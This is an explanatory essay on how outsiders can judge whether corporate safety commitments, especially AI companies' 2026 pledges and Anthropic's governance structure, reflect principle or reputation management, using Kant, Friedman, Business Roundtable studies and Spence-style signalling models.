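# Telling principled corporate commitments from reputation management

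## The two explanations and why the difference matters

Companies regularly promise to behave better than the law requires. A clothing firm says it will drop suppliers that employ children, or an AI company says it will hold a model back until tests show that it is safe. Customers, job applicants, investors and regulators have to decide how much to believe without seeing the meetings where the company made its decision. With any such promise, the company may value the responsible conduct, or it may value only what it gains from looking responsible. Economists, management researchers and philosophers have all worked on telling these two explanations apart. Most of the recent cases come from AI companies, which make promises about very large dangers and do most of their work where outsiders cannot watch.

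### The dispute of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resigned and called for a pause in AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that he believes people at Anthropic know how dangerous the technology is but are "locked in a race" to build it first. A spokesperson replied, in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, that Anthropic had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the risks. In the same weeks, the chief executives of Anthropic and its rival OpenAI called their best models dangerous and asked for regulation and independent testing before release. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would push for mandatory national safety requirements.

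Both companies also planned to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, Garance Burke asked what they had to gain. She pointed to the coming US midterm elections and to the money that the labs and their investors stood to make on the stock market. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told her that the industry is more comfortable discussing unproven threats than data centres, surveillance or the use of AI in war.

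Anthropic's spokesperson responded that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. If so, the calls began well before the share sale, and the sale can explain at most why they intensified in September. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed to OpenAI's recent pause in training its most advanced models. OpenAI had also put off its own listing, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), so the immediate financial motive fits Anthropic better than OpenAI.

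In November, *The MisAnthropic Statement* made a sharper charge, aimed only at Anthropic. It accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, of weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for rules that serve itself. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement and that it appeared on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. In its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the nonprofit complained of a "disconnect" between the company's safety branding and its conduct.

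The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the mathematician Peter Scholze. They also include people who run other AI businesses, such as Igor Babuschkin of River AI and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, some of whom may gain if Anthropic's reputation for safety suffers. That is no reason to think the charges are false, but anyone who scrutinizes Anthropic's warnings because of a share sale has similar grounds to scrutinize the signatures of its competitors.

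The statement makes three claims that need different evidence. The first, that Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledges to pause, is about conduct, and documents can settle it. The second, that the company "uses safety branding to court investors," is about motive, which documents seldom settle. The third, that it is "not a safe AI company," is a judgment about danger, and it could be right even if everyone at Anthropic is sincere.

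Anthropic has replied that safety and commercial success go together by design. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the company had sought "a race to the top on safety", in which AI companies compete on safety because one of them has shown that careful building can be profitable. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, promised at the stock exchange on the first day of trading that the company would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports a fuller answer he had given in October to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, in which he listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer.

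The race to the top makes a company's motive harder to identify. When a company openly says that responsible conduct will win it customers, a reputational gain is part of its stated plan, and either a sincere or an insincere company could adopt that plan.

### The explanations, stated precisely

*Principled behaviour* is conduct a company would keep up even if it left the company somewhat worse off overall, because the company values the conduct. *Reputation management* is conduct a company chooses in order to influence what customers, staff, investors or governments believe. Either can explain a *commitment*, a public statement that the company will or will not do something.

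When we say that a company values some conduct, we mean that the people who control the company would keep up that conduct even at a cost, or that they have set up rules that would hold their successors to it. This is shorthand, because only people can have values. The economist Milton Friedman (1970) made the same point about responsibilities in *A Friedman doctrine*.

A company can behave well for reasons that have nothing to do with either conscience or image, and at least three of these are common. Yet critics usually argue as if a company that is not principled must be managing its image. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, says Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. Academic writers use the term *ethics-washing*, which *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) defines as ethics becoming "a reputational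 asset rather than a binding constraint".

One explanation is ordinary business sense, meaning the conduct would be profitable even if nobody outside the company heard of it. A company that guards its models against theft protects its own property. Supporting regulation can also make business sense when the rules would burden competitors more. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among the critics who say this could amount to regulatory capture, where rules made in the name of safety entrench the largest companies. Amodei answers that developers of open-weight models cannot revoke access or repair safeguards after release, which may be true even if his company benefits from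 the scrutiny.

A company may also disclose a risk because the law requires it. US securities law requires a company selling shares to disclose the material risks to its business, and punishes omissions. Anthropic's prospectus, which it had to file to sell shares, includes a warning that advanced AI could bring catastrophic or existential risks. Some readers took this as proof of unusual candour, but the legal requirement explains why the prospectus includes a warning of this kind, even though the law did not dictate the wording.

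Some managers spend the company's money on causes of their own. From outside, this looks just like principled behaviour by the company, and it works the same way until the managers leave or the owners stop them. In a company controlled by its founders, there is almost no difference between the two.

A company may also have several motives at once. Three board members may all vote to delay a product, one because they fear a disaster, one because they fear a lawsuit and one because they are thinking about press coverage. It is therefore more useful to ask how much the company would give up to keep its commitment than to ask which motive was the real one.

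Suppose a delay costs a company $100 million in sales, and it expects $120 million in extra business from customers who admire its caution. Even an *opportunist*, a company that values responsible conduct only for the profit it brings, would delay. If the admiration were worth only $40 million, the opportunist would ship the product. A company that still delayed would be giving up $60 million, and an outsider would like to know the most it would be willing to give up.

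### The honest shopkeeper

The philosophical problem is much older than AI. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant held that a morally good act must not only conform to the moral law but also be done for the law's sake. His example is a shopkeeper who charges inexperienced customers the same price as everyone else. In the English version in *Primary texts for Kantian ethics*, he may do so because it is a buyers' market and he does not want to lose business. Customers are served honestly either way, so nobody can infer from the honest price that he acted on principle.

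The philosopher David Velleman retells Kant's case with two shopkeepers. One gives correct change because he wants to attract customers. The other would prefer to shortchange them and refrains solely because it is forbidden. Only the second man's act has what Kant called moral worth. Kant was interested in who deserves moral credit, which an outsider judging a company doesn't need to decide. But the case also shows that the two men are easy to tell apart only when honesty and advantage conflict. A buyers' market hides the difference because honesty attracts customers, but when goods run short and customers have nowhere else to go, the first man no longer has that reason to be honest.

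The AI companies' appeals for regulation in 2026 don't, on their own, show whether the companies were acting on principle or out of self-interest. A company that sincerely wanted to slow down might well ask for binding rules, because it would lose ground to less cautious rivals if it slowed down alone. Fortune (2026) reported that experts gave this explanation when the labs called for a government-backed slowdown in July. But a company would also ask for rules if it expected them to hurt its competitors more than itself, or if it wanted to look responsible before a share sale.

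Friedman argued from the owners' side and left less room for principle. An executive is an employee of the people who own the business. If he spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interest justifies, he is spending their money on his cause, which amounts to taxing them without a vote. If the spending does serve the company's interest, the company has sacrificed nothing. Friedman's example is a big employer in a small town that pays for local amenities, which may help it attract good workers, pay lower wages and lose less to theft. He called social responsibility in such cases a "cloak" for actions that the company would justify on other grounds, with goodwill as a by-product. He was not very indignant about this, since he thought public opinion had made the cloak profitable.

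Friedman's argument holds up well as a warning to look for the profit before crediting a company with a sacrifice. It is weaker as a claim that companies cannot act on principle, because that depends on what their owners want. Oren Cass, in a collection of replies published by American Compass, objected that Friedman assumed owners generally want as much money as possible, while many sole proprietors and closely held firms visibly do not run their businesses that way. Friedman himself allowed that a proprietor may spend his own money as he likes, and that some people set up corporations for purposes other than profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form in which the board must balance the shareholders' interests against a social mission. Its investors knew that when they bought, so it is hard to say that a costly safety decision would cheat them. But the legal form does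 not settle whether the company will make such decisions.

### When the motive matters

Motive matters to outsiders in practice because it predicts how a company will behave when its incentives change. While caution attracts customers, a principled company and an opportunistic one may behave identically for years. Their behavior diverges when caution stops being profitable, and by then an outsider may already have joined the company, bought its shares or decided against a law.

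A share sale is a change of this kind. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if a company makes safety decisions that are bad for the bottom line, "the stock price will react" and investors will have reason to pressure the company. He imagined a dispute over whether to delay a very advanced model by a couple of months for extra tests. Anthropic has a body meant for such disputes, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint four of the seven directors. But the seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of the voting shareholders backs them. The outcome would therefore depend a good deal on what the founders want.

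One can object that only a company's conduct matters, not its motives. The child in Kant's shop got the right change whatever the shopkeeper's reasons. If an AI company's safeguards stop someone from building a weapon, the people who would have died have no reason to mind that the company adopted them as advertising.

That view is enough for many purposes. It is enough when the conduct is finished and anyone can check it, as with the change on the counter, or when somebody with power can keep checking. A regulator who can inspect a factory and fine its owner doesn't need to know the owner's motives. The view is also enough for assigning blame for harm already done. Khlaaf's complaint that Anthropic paid too little attention to present-day harms, such as the use of Claude in fraud, would stand whatever anyone at the company intended. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026),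 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that Anthropic does not behave sensibly even by the worldview its own leaders express. His argument doesn't depend on motives either, because a sincere company can be inconsistent.

The view fails for promises about situations that have not come up yet. When Amodei says that Anthropic will take "as long as is necessary" before training or releasing a system, the hard case is still to come, so outsiders have no conduct to inspect. They can only estimate what sort of company is making the promise.

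Good motives do not make a company safe, though. Coxon described the people at Anthropic as understanding the danger and racing anyway, on the theory that nobody else would be as responsible. If that theory is wrong, their sincerity makes things worse, because it will keep them racing.

### Signals

The underlying difficulty is what economists call *information asymmetry*, where one side knows something that matters to the other but that the other cannot see. A company's leaders know, more or less, what they would give up for safety, but outsiders have to infer it from *signals*, which are observable statements or acts that provide evidence about what they cannot observe.

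*Cheap talk*, a statement that a company can make just as easily, and usually at no expense, whether or not it is true, is nearly worthless as a signal. Any company can say that safety comes first. Wilfley and colleagues collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website, published up to mid-2025, and counted the words. Forms of "safe" appeared 687 times in 2024 and forms of "ethics" 7 times. Wilfley and colleagues see a narrowing of the moral vocabulary, and they may be right, although the counts are raw totals and so also rise when a company publishes more. But an opportunistic company can use the word "safe" as easily as a principled one. The joint commitment that AI companies made at the White House in September 2026 raises the same problem, unless the companies would lose something by breaking it.

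A *costly signal* is a statement or act that leaves the sender worse off, either immediately or if the sender later backs down. Amodei's list of nine decisions was an attempt to provide such signals. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, compared the list with Calvin's nine complaints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). The complaints included deals for $500 billion of computing power and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic had given up a good deal through the decisions on Amodei's list, but thought that other considerations, some not obvious to the public, had forced several of them. This is another example of information asymmetry, because the company knows what it gave up and whether it had a real alternative, while outsiders mostly have to take its word.

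A reputation for safety can also hurt a company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reported that Anthropic told prospective investors its views on AI safety might bring political backlash and disproportionate regulation. If that is right, the safety image is partly a liability, and anyone who explains it as marketing has to show that it helps the company more than it hurts. However, the filing is weak evidence of the size of the harm, because companies can be punished for omitting risks and lawyers tend to list everything.

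Critics send signals too. Adding a name to a web page costs most people very little, while Coxon gave up his job.

An assessment starts by identifying what the company chose, when, and what else it could have done, because some announcements describe a course the company could not have avoided. The next step is to estimate the *forgone profit*, which is the profit the company expected to make had it not taken the responsible course, and compare it with the *reputational return*, the gain it expected from being seen to act responsibly. Because a single decision may be luck or show, the assessor then examines the company's record, especially its *follow-through*, which is whether it kept its promises once they became expensive. After that, the assessor looks at what the company does where it expects no audience and has little to gain for its image. The last step is to combine the evidence,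 because almost every item, taken alone, is something an opportunist might also have done.

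## Establishing whether a decision was taken

Before asking why a company did something, an outsider has to find out whether it made a decision at all. Suppose an AI company announces that it will hold back a new model for three months of safety tests. If its engineers had already told the chief executive that the model would not work properly before then, the delay would have happened anyway, so the company did not choose it or give anything up.

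A company takes a *decision* when someone with the power to commit it chooses one course of action while another is available, and the company then acts differently from how it otherwise would have. A *public relations move* is an announcement with no such decision behind it. Neither definition depends on motive. A company that delays a finished model purely to impress investors has taken a decision. A pledge that changes nothing is a public relations move, even if the chief executive who makes it believes every word.

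Publicity is not evidence that a promise is empty, though critics often treat it that way. A clothing firm that holds a press conference about dropping a supplier that employs children has still cancelled the contract. Some decisions need publicity. Customers return a dangerous toy only if they hear of the recall, and a company can make it hard for itself to back out of a promise only if people know what it promised. A better test is what remains if the announcement is set aside. In the clothing firm's case, a cancelled contract remains. If nothing remains except the work of drafting the announcement, it was a public relations move.

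### Four questions

Outsiders can ask four things about any announced decision.

| Question | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Who had the authority to decide, and did they approve it? | The person or body able to order the change approved it, on a known date | Someone promised a thing that only the board or another department could deliver |
| What money, staff or rights moved? | The company changed a budget, reassigned people, signed or cancelled a contract, or gave outsiders a right they can use | The same people do the same work under a new name |
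| What would have happened without the decision? | A plan, an offer or a forecast shows a real alternative that the company gave up | The company was doing it already, had to do it by law, or had no other option |
| Who can undo it? | Reversal needs the consent of somebody outside the group that made the promise, or at least a public notice | The people who made the promise can quietly drop it |

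The level of approval should fit the size of the change the company says it is making, so the right authority is not always the board. A head of security, for example, can decide to encrypt a server, and it would be odd for directors to vote on it.

Refusals are hard to trace through budgets, because a company that turns down a contract spends nothing and hires nobody. An assessor has to look instead for the opportunity the company gave up, such as a withdrawn bid. Rights can also matter more than money. For example, a company that lets an outside auditor publish findings without its consent gives up an important right but spends almost nothing.

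The alternative to a commitment is usually the hardest thing to establish, because the company holds the evidence. Internal documents written before the announcement are the best evidence, since nobody wrote them to support it. If those aren't available, an assessor can look at what similar companies did when they faced the same choice.

A company can take a real decision even if it can easily reverse it. If a chief executive delays a model's release on Monday and then releases it on Tuesday, the company still decided to delay it. The ease of reversal affects how far outsiders can rely on the promise.

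### Whether a company can intend anything

Asking what a company decided assumes that a company can decide. Some philosophers think it literally can. Peter French (1979), in *The Corporation as a Moral Person*, argued that every corporation has an internal decision structure with two parts: a chart of positions and reporting lines, and a set of rules, usually found in its charter and policies, for recognising when a decision counts as the corporation's own. As papers move up the chart and executives vote under the rules, many people's reasons and acts become one corporate decision. French imagined three executives voting on whether Gulf Oil should join a uranium cartel. Each may have private reasons for voting yes. French held that if they vote in their official roles and in line with company policy, Gulf itself has joined, and for Gulf's reasons.

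In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit reached a similar conclusion through a puzzle about voting. A board of three directors, for example, might be considering a new model.

| | This model is dangerous | We should delay dangerous models | We should delay this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
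| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but a board that follows the majority on each proposition will declare the model dangerous, adopt a policy of delaying dangerous models, and ship it anyway. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that any method that settles each proposition by the members' votes on that proposition, and that treats all members alike and all propositions alike, will fail to give a complete and consistent set of views for some combinations of opinion. The board can avoid the inconsistency by letting its votes on the danger and the policy decide whether to delay the model. It then delays the model although two of its three directors think it should not. This is why List and Pettit hold that a group can have a view of its own, which nobody can infer by counting its members' views.

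In *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do*, Manuel Velasquez (1983) rejected the idea that corporations can have intentions. He argued that an intention belongs to an agent who forms it and carries it out with his or her own body, and that a corporation acts only through other people's bodies. On his account, "Gulf intended to join" is a figure of speech, and a risky one if it distracts from the people who had the intention.

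When people in a company disagree, an assessor would look for different evidence under each of these theories. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and that executives had pressed for faster testing. For French, the staff's concerns were never OpenAI's position because nobody with authority adopted them, so the assessor would look at the order the executives gave. List and Pettit would examine the procedure, particularly whether a finding of danger by the safety staff could by itself block a release or was one opinion among many. Velasquez would ask which executives pressed for speed and whether they still have their jobs.

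On French's view, a founder's promise in an interview commits the company only if the founder has the power to commit it, so the assessor should find the resolution or policy behind it. On List and Pettit's view, employees' sincerity is poor evidence of what the company will do, and a gap between the company's warnings and its products is poor evidence that anyone lied. On Velasquez's view, a promise depends on particular people, so an assessor should look again whenever one of them leaves. An assessor can use all three views without settling the metaphysics, because evidence about individuals is most useful for forecasting the next year or two, while evidence about rules matters more for promises that have to outlast those individuals.

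### Policies that stay on paper

The right people can approve a policy without changing the daily work. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained why this is so common. Organisations adopt the offices, plans and procedures that society expects of them because having these brings support, whether or not they improve the work. When a procedure gets in the way, managers often keep it on paper but do the work without following it, which Meyer and Rowan called *decoupling*. They avoid close inspection, keep goals vague and count activities instead of results. In their example, a hospital can show that it treats patients without having to show that it cures them. An AI company could likewise report how many safety tests it ran without saying whether any result changed a release date.

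In *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001), James Westphal and Edward Zajac found that many US companies that announced share buyback programmes did not follow through, especially where top executives had power over the board. Boards authorise such programmes, so to identify these companies an assessor would have had to check whether they spent money on buybacks, not just whether the programme was properly authorised.

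*CSR as Aspirational Talk*, by Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen (2013), defends some promises that run ahead of practice. They argued that talking is a way of acting, and that a company that publicly describes an ideal it has not reached gives its staff and critics a standard to quote back at it. If outsiders punish every gap between words and conduct, careful companies will promise only what they already do, and nobody will have a higher standard to push them towards.

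Punishing companies for stating ambitions can discourage ambition, but an opportunist can offer that defence every year. Aspirational talk deserves more patience when it comes with a date, a measure, and a person inside the company responsible for closing the gap between what it says and what it does. Even then, the company earns no credit yet, and an assessor should note the promise and come back to it.

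### The Business Roundtable statement

The best-studied test case predates the AI disputes. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large US companies, published a Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation, which newspapers called a revolution. The statement's 181 signatories committed to deliver value to all "stakeholders", meaning employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders.

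For *Was the Business Roundtable Statement on Corporate Purpose Mostly for Show?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020) wrote to the press offices of 173 companies whose chief executives had signed the statement and asked who had approved the decision. Of the 48 companies that gave a clear answer, 47 said the chief executive had approved it without the board, and one said the board had approved it. Bebchuk and Tallarita reason that boards normally vote on major acquisitions or changes of strategy, and that even a domineering chief executive would pressure the board to approve such a decision rather than bypass it. They think the most likely explanation is that the chief executives did not expect the statement to change much. Two companies told them as much, saying that it affirmed what they already did.

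Only 28% of the companies answered, and press officers may not always know what a board did. Morrison (2020) points out in *BRT Statement of Corporate Purpose* that the conclusion assumes the other companies would have answered the same way. But a board vote for the statement would have been flattering to report, so it is hard to see why companies that had held one would have stayed silent more often than the others.

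Morrison defended the signatories mainly by arguing that no board vote was necessary. She quotes a clarification that the Roundtable's staff issued after investors reacted with alarm. The Roundtable explained that its 1997 statement had not matched the way its members ran their companies, and that the group did not support "radical changes to corporate governance structures". On Morrison's account, the chief executives were restating long-held principles, which boards are not asked to approve.

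This answers the complaint about authority by conceding that the companies would have acted the same way without the statement. If the signatories were already doing everything in it, they decided nothing by signing it. The Roundtable had also described the statement differently, as "moving away from shareholder primacy". A year later its president, Joshua Bolten, wrote that the companies had "held to their commitments", which would be little achievement if those commitments required no change.

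Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, then looked for changes in the two years after the statement, using more than 600 documents from the 128 US public companies that had joined. Most of the companies that updated their governance guidelines kept an explicit commitment to putting shareholders first. Shareholders at 26 of the companies proposed steps to carry out the statement. All 26 companies opposed the proposals, and most said outright that joining had not required any change. None of the 128 tied directors' pay to how stakeholders fared.

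These documents mostly concern governance, and a company can raise wages or treat suppliers better without amending its bylaws. Still, when shareholders asked the companies what the statement obliged them to do, none acknowledged that it required any change. Companies can also use stakeholder language to justify opposite choices. Pajuste and Toniolo observe in *Corporate Response to the War in Ukraine* that after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, companies appealed to their stakeholders' interests both when they left Russia and when they stayed.

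Bebchuk and Tallarita conclude that the statement was "mostly for show". Their evidence strongly supports the narrower claim that the signatories did not decide to change how they treat stakeholders. It is weaker evidence that the signatories were insincere, because a chief executive who honestly thought the company already treated its workers well would have signed too.

### The White House joint commitment

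On 29 September 2026, after a meeting with President Trump, six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, Sundar Pichai signed for Alphabet, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

The document has four points. Each company will run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, during training and in use, with attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats. The controls must also stop models from breaking into computer systems. Each company will give an internal team the power to check that the controls work as intended. The rest deals with outside assessment, and Duball reports that the document also calls for an independent board-level committee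 to review progress reports on the controls. The White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

Chief executives signed the document at the White House, which is good initial evidence of authority. But an independent committee of directors has to be created by the board, so a dated board resolution would be good evidence that a company had decided something. Contracts with outside auditors would be evidence that it had committed money and granted rights, especially if the terms let the auditors see what they need and report what they find.

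It is harder to tell what the companies would have done without the pledge. Several had been testing and monitoring their models for years, and could keep the promise of internal controls by continuing to do so. The outside assessments and the board committee are more likely to require something new. The promise to check that controls work as intended has a separate weakness, because a control can run exactly as designed and still fail to reduce the danger. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012) describe this as decoupling means from ends in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, and argue that it is common in organisations that carry out their policies faithfully.

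Any of the six companies can abandon the pledge without permission, and the main penalty would be public embarrassment. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that make deceptive claims. Zuckerberg told reporters that the agreement was "a start" and would not be the only step. Duball describes it as a stopgap in place of federal legislation, which Trump opposes. If a voluntary pledge helps to prevent a binding law, even an opportunist has a reason to sign. Signing fits awkwardly with the companies' own requests for binding rules, though a company that wants a law may reasonably accept a pledge while it waits.

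The joint commitment is a set of promises by people with authority, but each company would still have to carry it out through decisions by its board and in its budget. The same industry made voluntary promises at the White House in 2023, and researchers later scored compliance with them. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among those that agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles in December 2026. Because the two latest pledges came about ten weeks apart, an assessor should ask what a company has to do under the newer one that it had not already promised in September.

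### Who can undo a promise at Anthropic

Anthropic has tried to address the risk of reversal through its ownership structure, mainly through the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint most of its directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by outside lawyers who helped design the trust, explained that the trust would gain this power over time. The trustees have no financial stake in the company.

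Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes how this works, along with a new arrangement for the founders. The trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it choose some of the directors and remove those it has chosen. The seven co-founders hold a single Class F share through a company they own together. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on everything that goes to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Public investors bought Class A shares, which together can never carry more than 49.9% of those votes. Employees other than the founders get shares that vote only on limited matters.

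The founders' share of Anthropic does not shrink when the company issues more stock. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) cites an estimate that the company kept about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it. The new investors got no control in return, so they cannot outvote the founders to force the company to drop a safety promise.

The structure protects the trustees' power to choose directors, but not any particular safety promise. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the filing expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. If executives dropped a promised test the day before a launch, the trustees could advise against that decision and replace directors afterwards, but they could not order the test.

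The founders can also dissolve the trust with the shareholders' backing, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the filing to mean that the founders and employees can together overrule it. Both routes require the founders' agreement. Such powers used to be harder to check. Before the share sale, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, examined the company's charter and found no way for other shareholders to override the trust, so any such mechanism had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

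Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that if most of Anthropic's founders cannot agree on how to vote their share, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. The founders therefore have less protection against the stock market when they are divided, and a costly safety measure might well divide them. Their share also disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so in the long run the trustees matter more than the founders.

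Mowshowitz doubts that the trustees are the right people for that, and sees them as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. At the time of the filing, the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. None is known mainly for work on AI safety. But trustees don't need to be safety researchers to notice that a company has broken its word and to remove the directors who allowed it, and people with established careers elsewhere may find that easier.

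The trust is stronger evidence than the founders' share. Setting up the trust was a real decision because it moved the right to choose most of the board to people outside the company, and Anthropic could have gone without it, as other companies do. The founders' share is more ordinary. Lichtenberg notes that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, and founders like to keep control whatever they plan to do with it. The share may stop investors from overturning Anthropic's promises, but the founders could still break them.

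### When a law holds the promise in place

A legislature can make a promise harder to drop. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of the most computationally demanding models and puts its main duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If a company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about a company's compliance with its framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published safety frameworks.

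Under SB 53 a company still writes most of the promises in its framework. It can weaken them, but it has to do so in public and give a reason, and until then it has to keep them. A framework is therefore much better evidence of a decision than the White House pledge, because anyone can compare the old and new versions and an official can penalise a company that ignores the one in force. However, the law may not last. Duball notes that Congress has already tried to override state AI rules.

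The legal duty also means that publishing a framework is no sign of principle, since an opportunist has to publish one too. The framework's contents are more revealing. One company might name the test result at which it will stop training a model, while another promises to take "appropriate measures". Both could satisfy the law, but only the first has given the attorney general something definite to enforce.

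## What a sacrifice shows

A sacrifice is evidence of principle only if a company without principles would not have made it. Losing money through a deliberate decision is not enough, because companies often spend money on their image, as a brewery does when it sponsors a football team. Economists have a fairly exact account of when a sacrifice is evidence of principle.

### Spence's job applicants

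The account began with Spence's (1973) *Job Market Signaling*, which considers an employer who cannot tell how productive an applicant is until some time after hiring, so hiring is like buying a lottery ticket. The employer can see some things that applicants cannot change, such as their age, and others that they can change by spending time or money, such as their education. Spence used the word "signals" only for the things they can change.

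In his example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Education does not make anyone more productive, but y units of it cost the less productive workers y in money and effort, and the more productive ones only y/2. Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least y* units is worth 2 and that everyone else is worth 1, and sets wages to match. A less productive worker ends up with 2 − y* by studying and 1 by not studying, and so will not study if y* is more than 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − y*/2 by studying, which is more than 1 if y* is less than 2. For any y* between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers study, and the employer's belief proves correct.

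Economists say that the signal then *separates* the two groups. If y* were 0.5, everybody would study, so the signal would *pool* the groups and the employer would soon find that educated workers were no better than average.

This works because studying costs the groups different amounts. If it cost them all the same, they would all make the same choice, however high the cost. Once y* is above 1, raising it further increases the productive workers' costs without giving the employer any new information. People arguing about companies often ask only how much a decision cost, when they should also ask whether it would have cost a sincere company less than an insincere one.

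*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies this way of thinking to AI. Rosenstock uses *beneficence signalling* to mean all the ways developers can convey that their technology, and the way they build it, will be good for society. These include ethics principles, press releases, audits, test scores and anything else outsiders can see, whether or not the company meant it as a message. Rosenstock argues that a declaration of ethical commitment cannot signal ethical intent on its own. It can do so only if the companies that make such declarations reliably behave ethically, and that link weakens once companies learn that declarations bring rewards. Costlier signals are harder to fake, but a company that sends very expensive ones may not survive against competitors that don't.

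### When an act separates

A delayed product may cost a principled company and an opportunist the same amount of money. The difference is that the principled company gets something it values in return. Let C be the forgone profit and V the expected reputational return. Let m be the value that the company puts on the conduct itself, which is the most it would pay for it if nobody would ever find out. For an opportunist, m is zero. Then:

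- an opportunist acts if V ≥ C
- a principled company acts if V + m ≥ C

The second condition is the same as V ≥ C − m, so the act separates the two companies only when C − m ≤ V < C. This is Spence's requirement in another form, because the act effectively costs the opportunist C and the principled company C − m.

Suppose that C is $100 million and m is $50 million.

| V ($ million) | Opportunist | Principled company | What outsiders learn |
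|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Acts, and gains 50 | Acts, and gains 100 counting m | Nothing |
| 60 | Does not act, since it would lose 40 | Acts, and gains 10 counting m | Whether the company is principled |
| 30 | Does not act, since it would lose 70 | Does not act, since it would lose 20 even counting m | Nothing |

When V is 150, a sincere company cannot show its sincerity through this decision. When V is 30, both companies decline, so declining does not prove that a company lacks principles. A critic who points to a safety measure a company rejected has shown only that the company valued the measure at less than its net price. The lower that price was, the more serious the criticism.

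A large cost proves little on its own because the company may recover it through a better reputation, so a smaller cost without that benefit can prove more. A company that spends $2 million on something nobody will hear about shows that it values the thing at $2 million or more. In general, if an act costs C and the company gains V in reputation, the act shows that the value the company places on the commitment itself, m, is at least C − V. Several such acts can narrow the range for m.

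A sacrifice can show principle only if the money does something for the cause. If a company burned $100 million in a public square, it would be no closer to any goal it valued, so m would be zero for every company and the burning would cost them all the same.

A costly act can also distinguish companies by something other than principle. *A Theory of Firm Opacity and Corporate Social Responsibility* (You and Chen, 2022) models a firm that cares only about profit and can do expensive good works in front of investors. The firm is more likely to do them when it has also made internal improvements that investors cannot see. Investors would therefore be right to take the good works as a sign that the firm is worth more, but not as a sign of conscience.

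In April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* says the model was so good at cybersecurity that Anthropic thought a broad release would be irresponsible. Anthropic instead gave access to selected technology partners so that defenders could get a head start.

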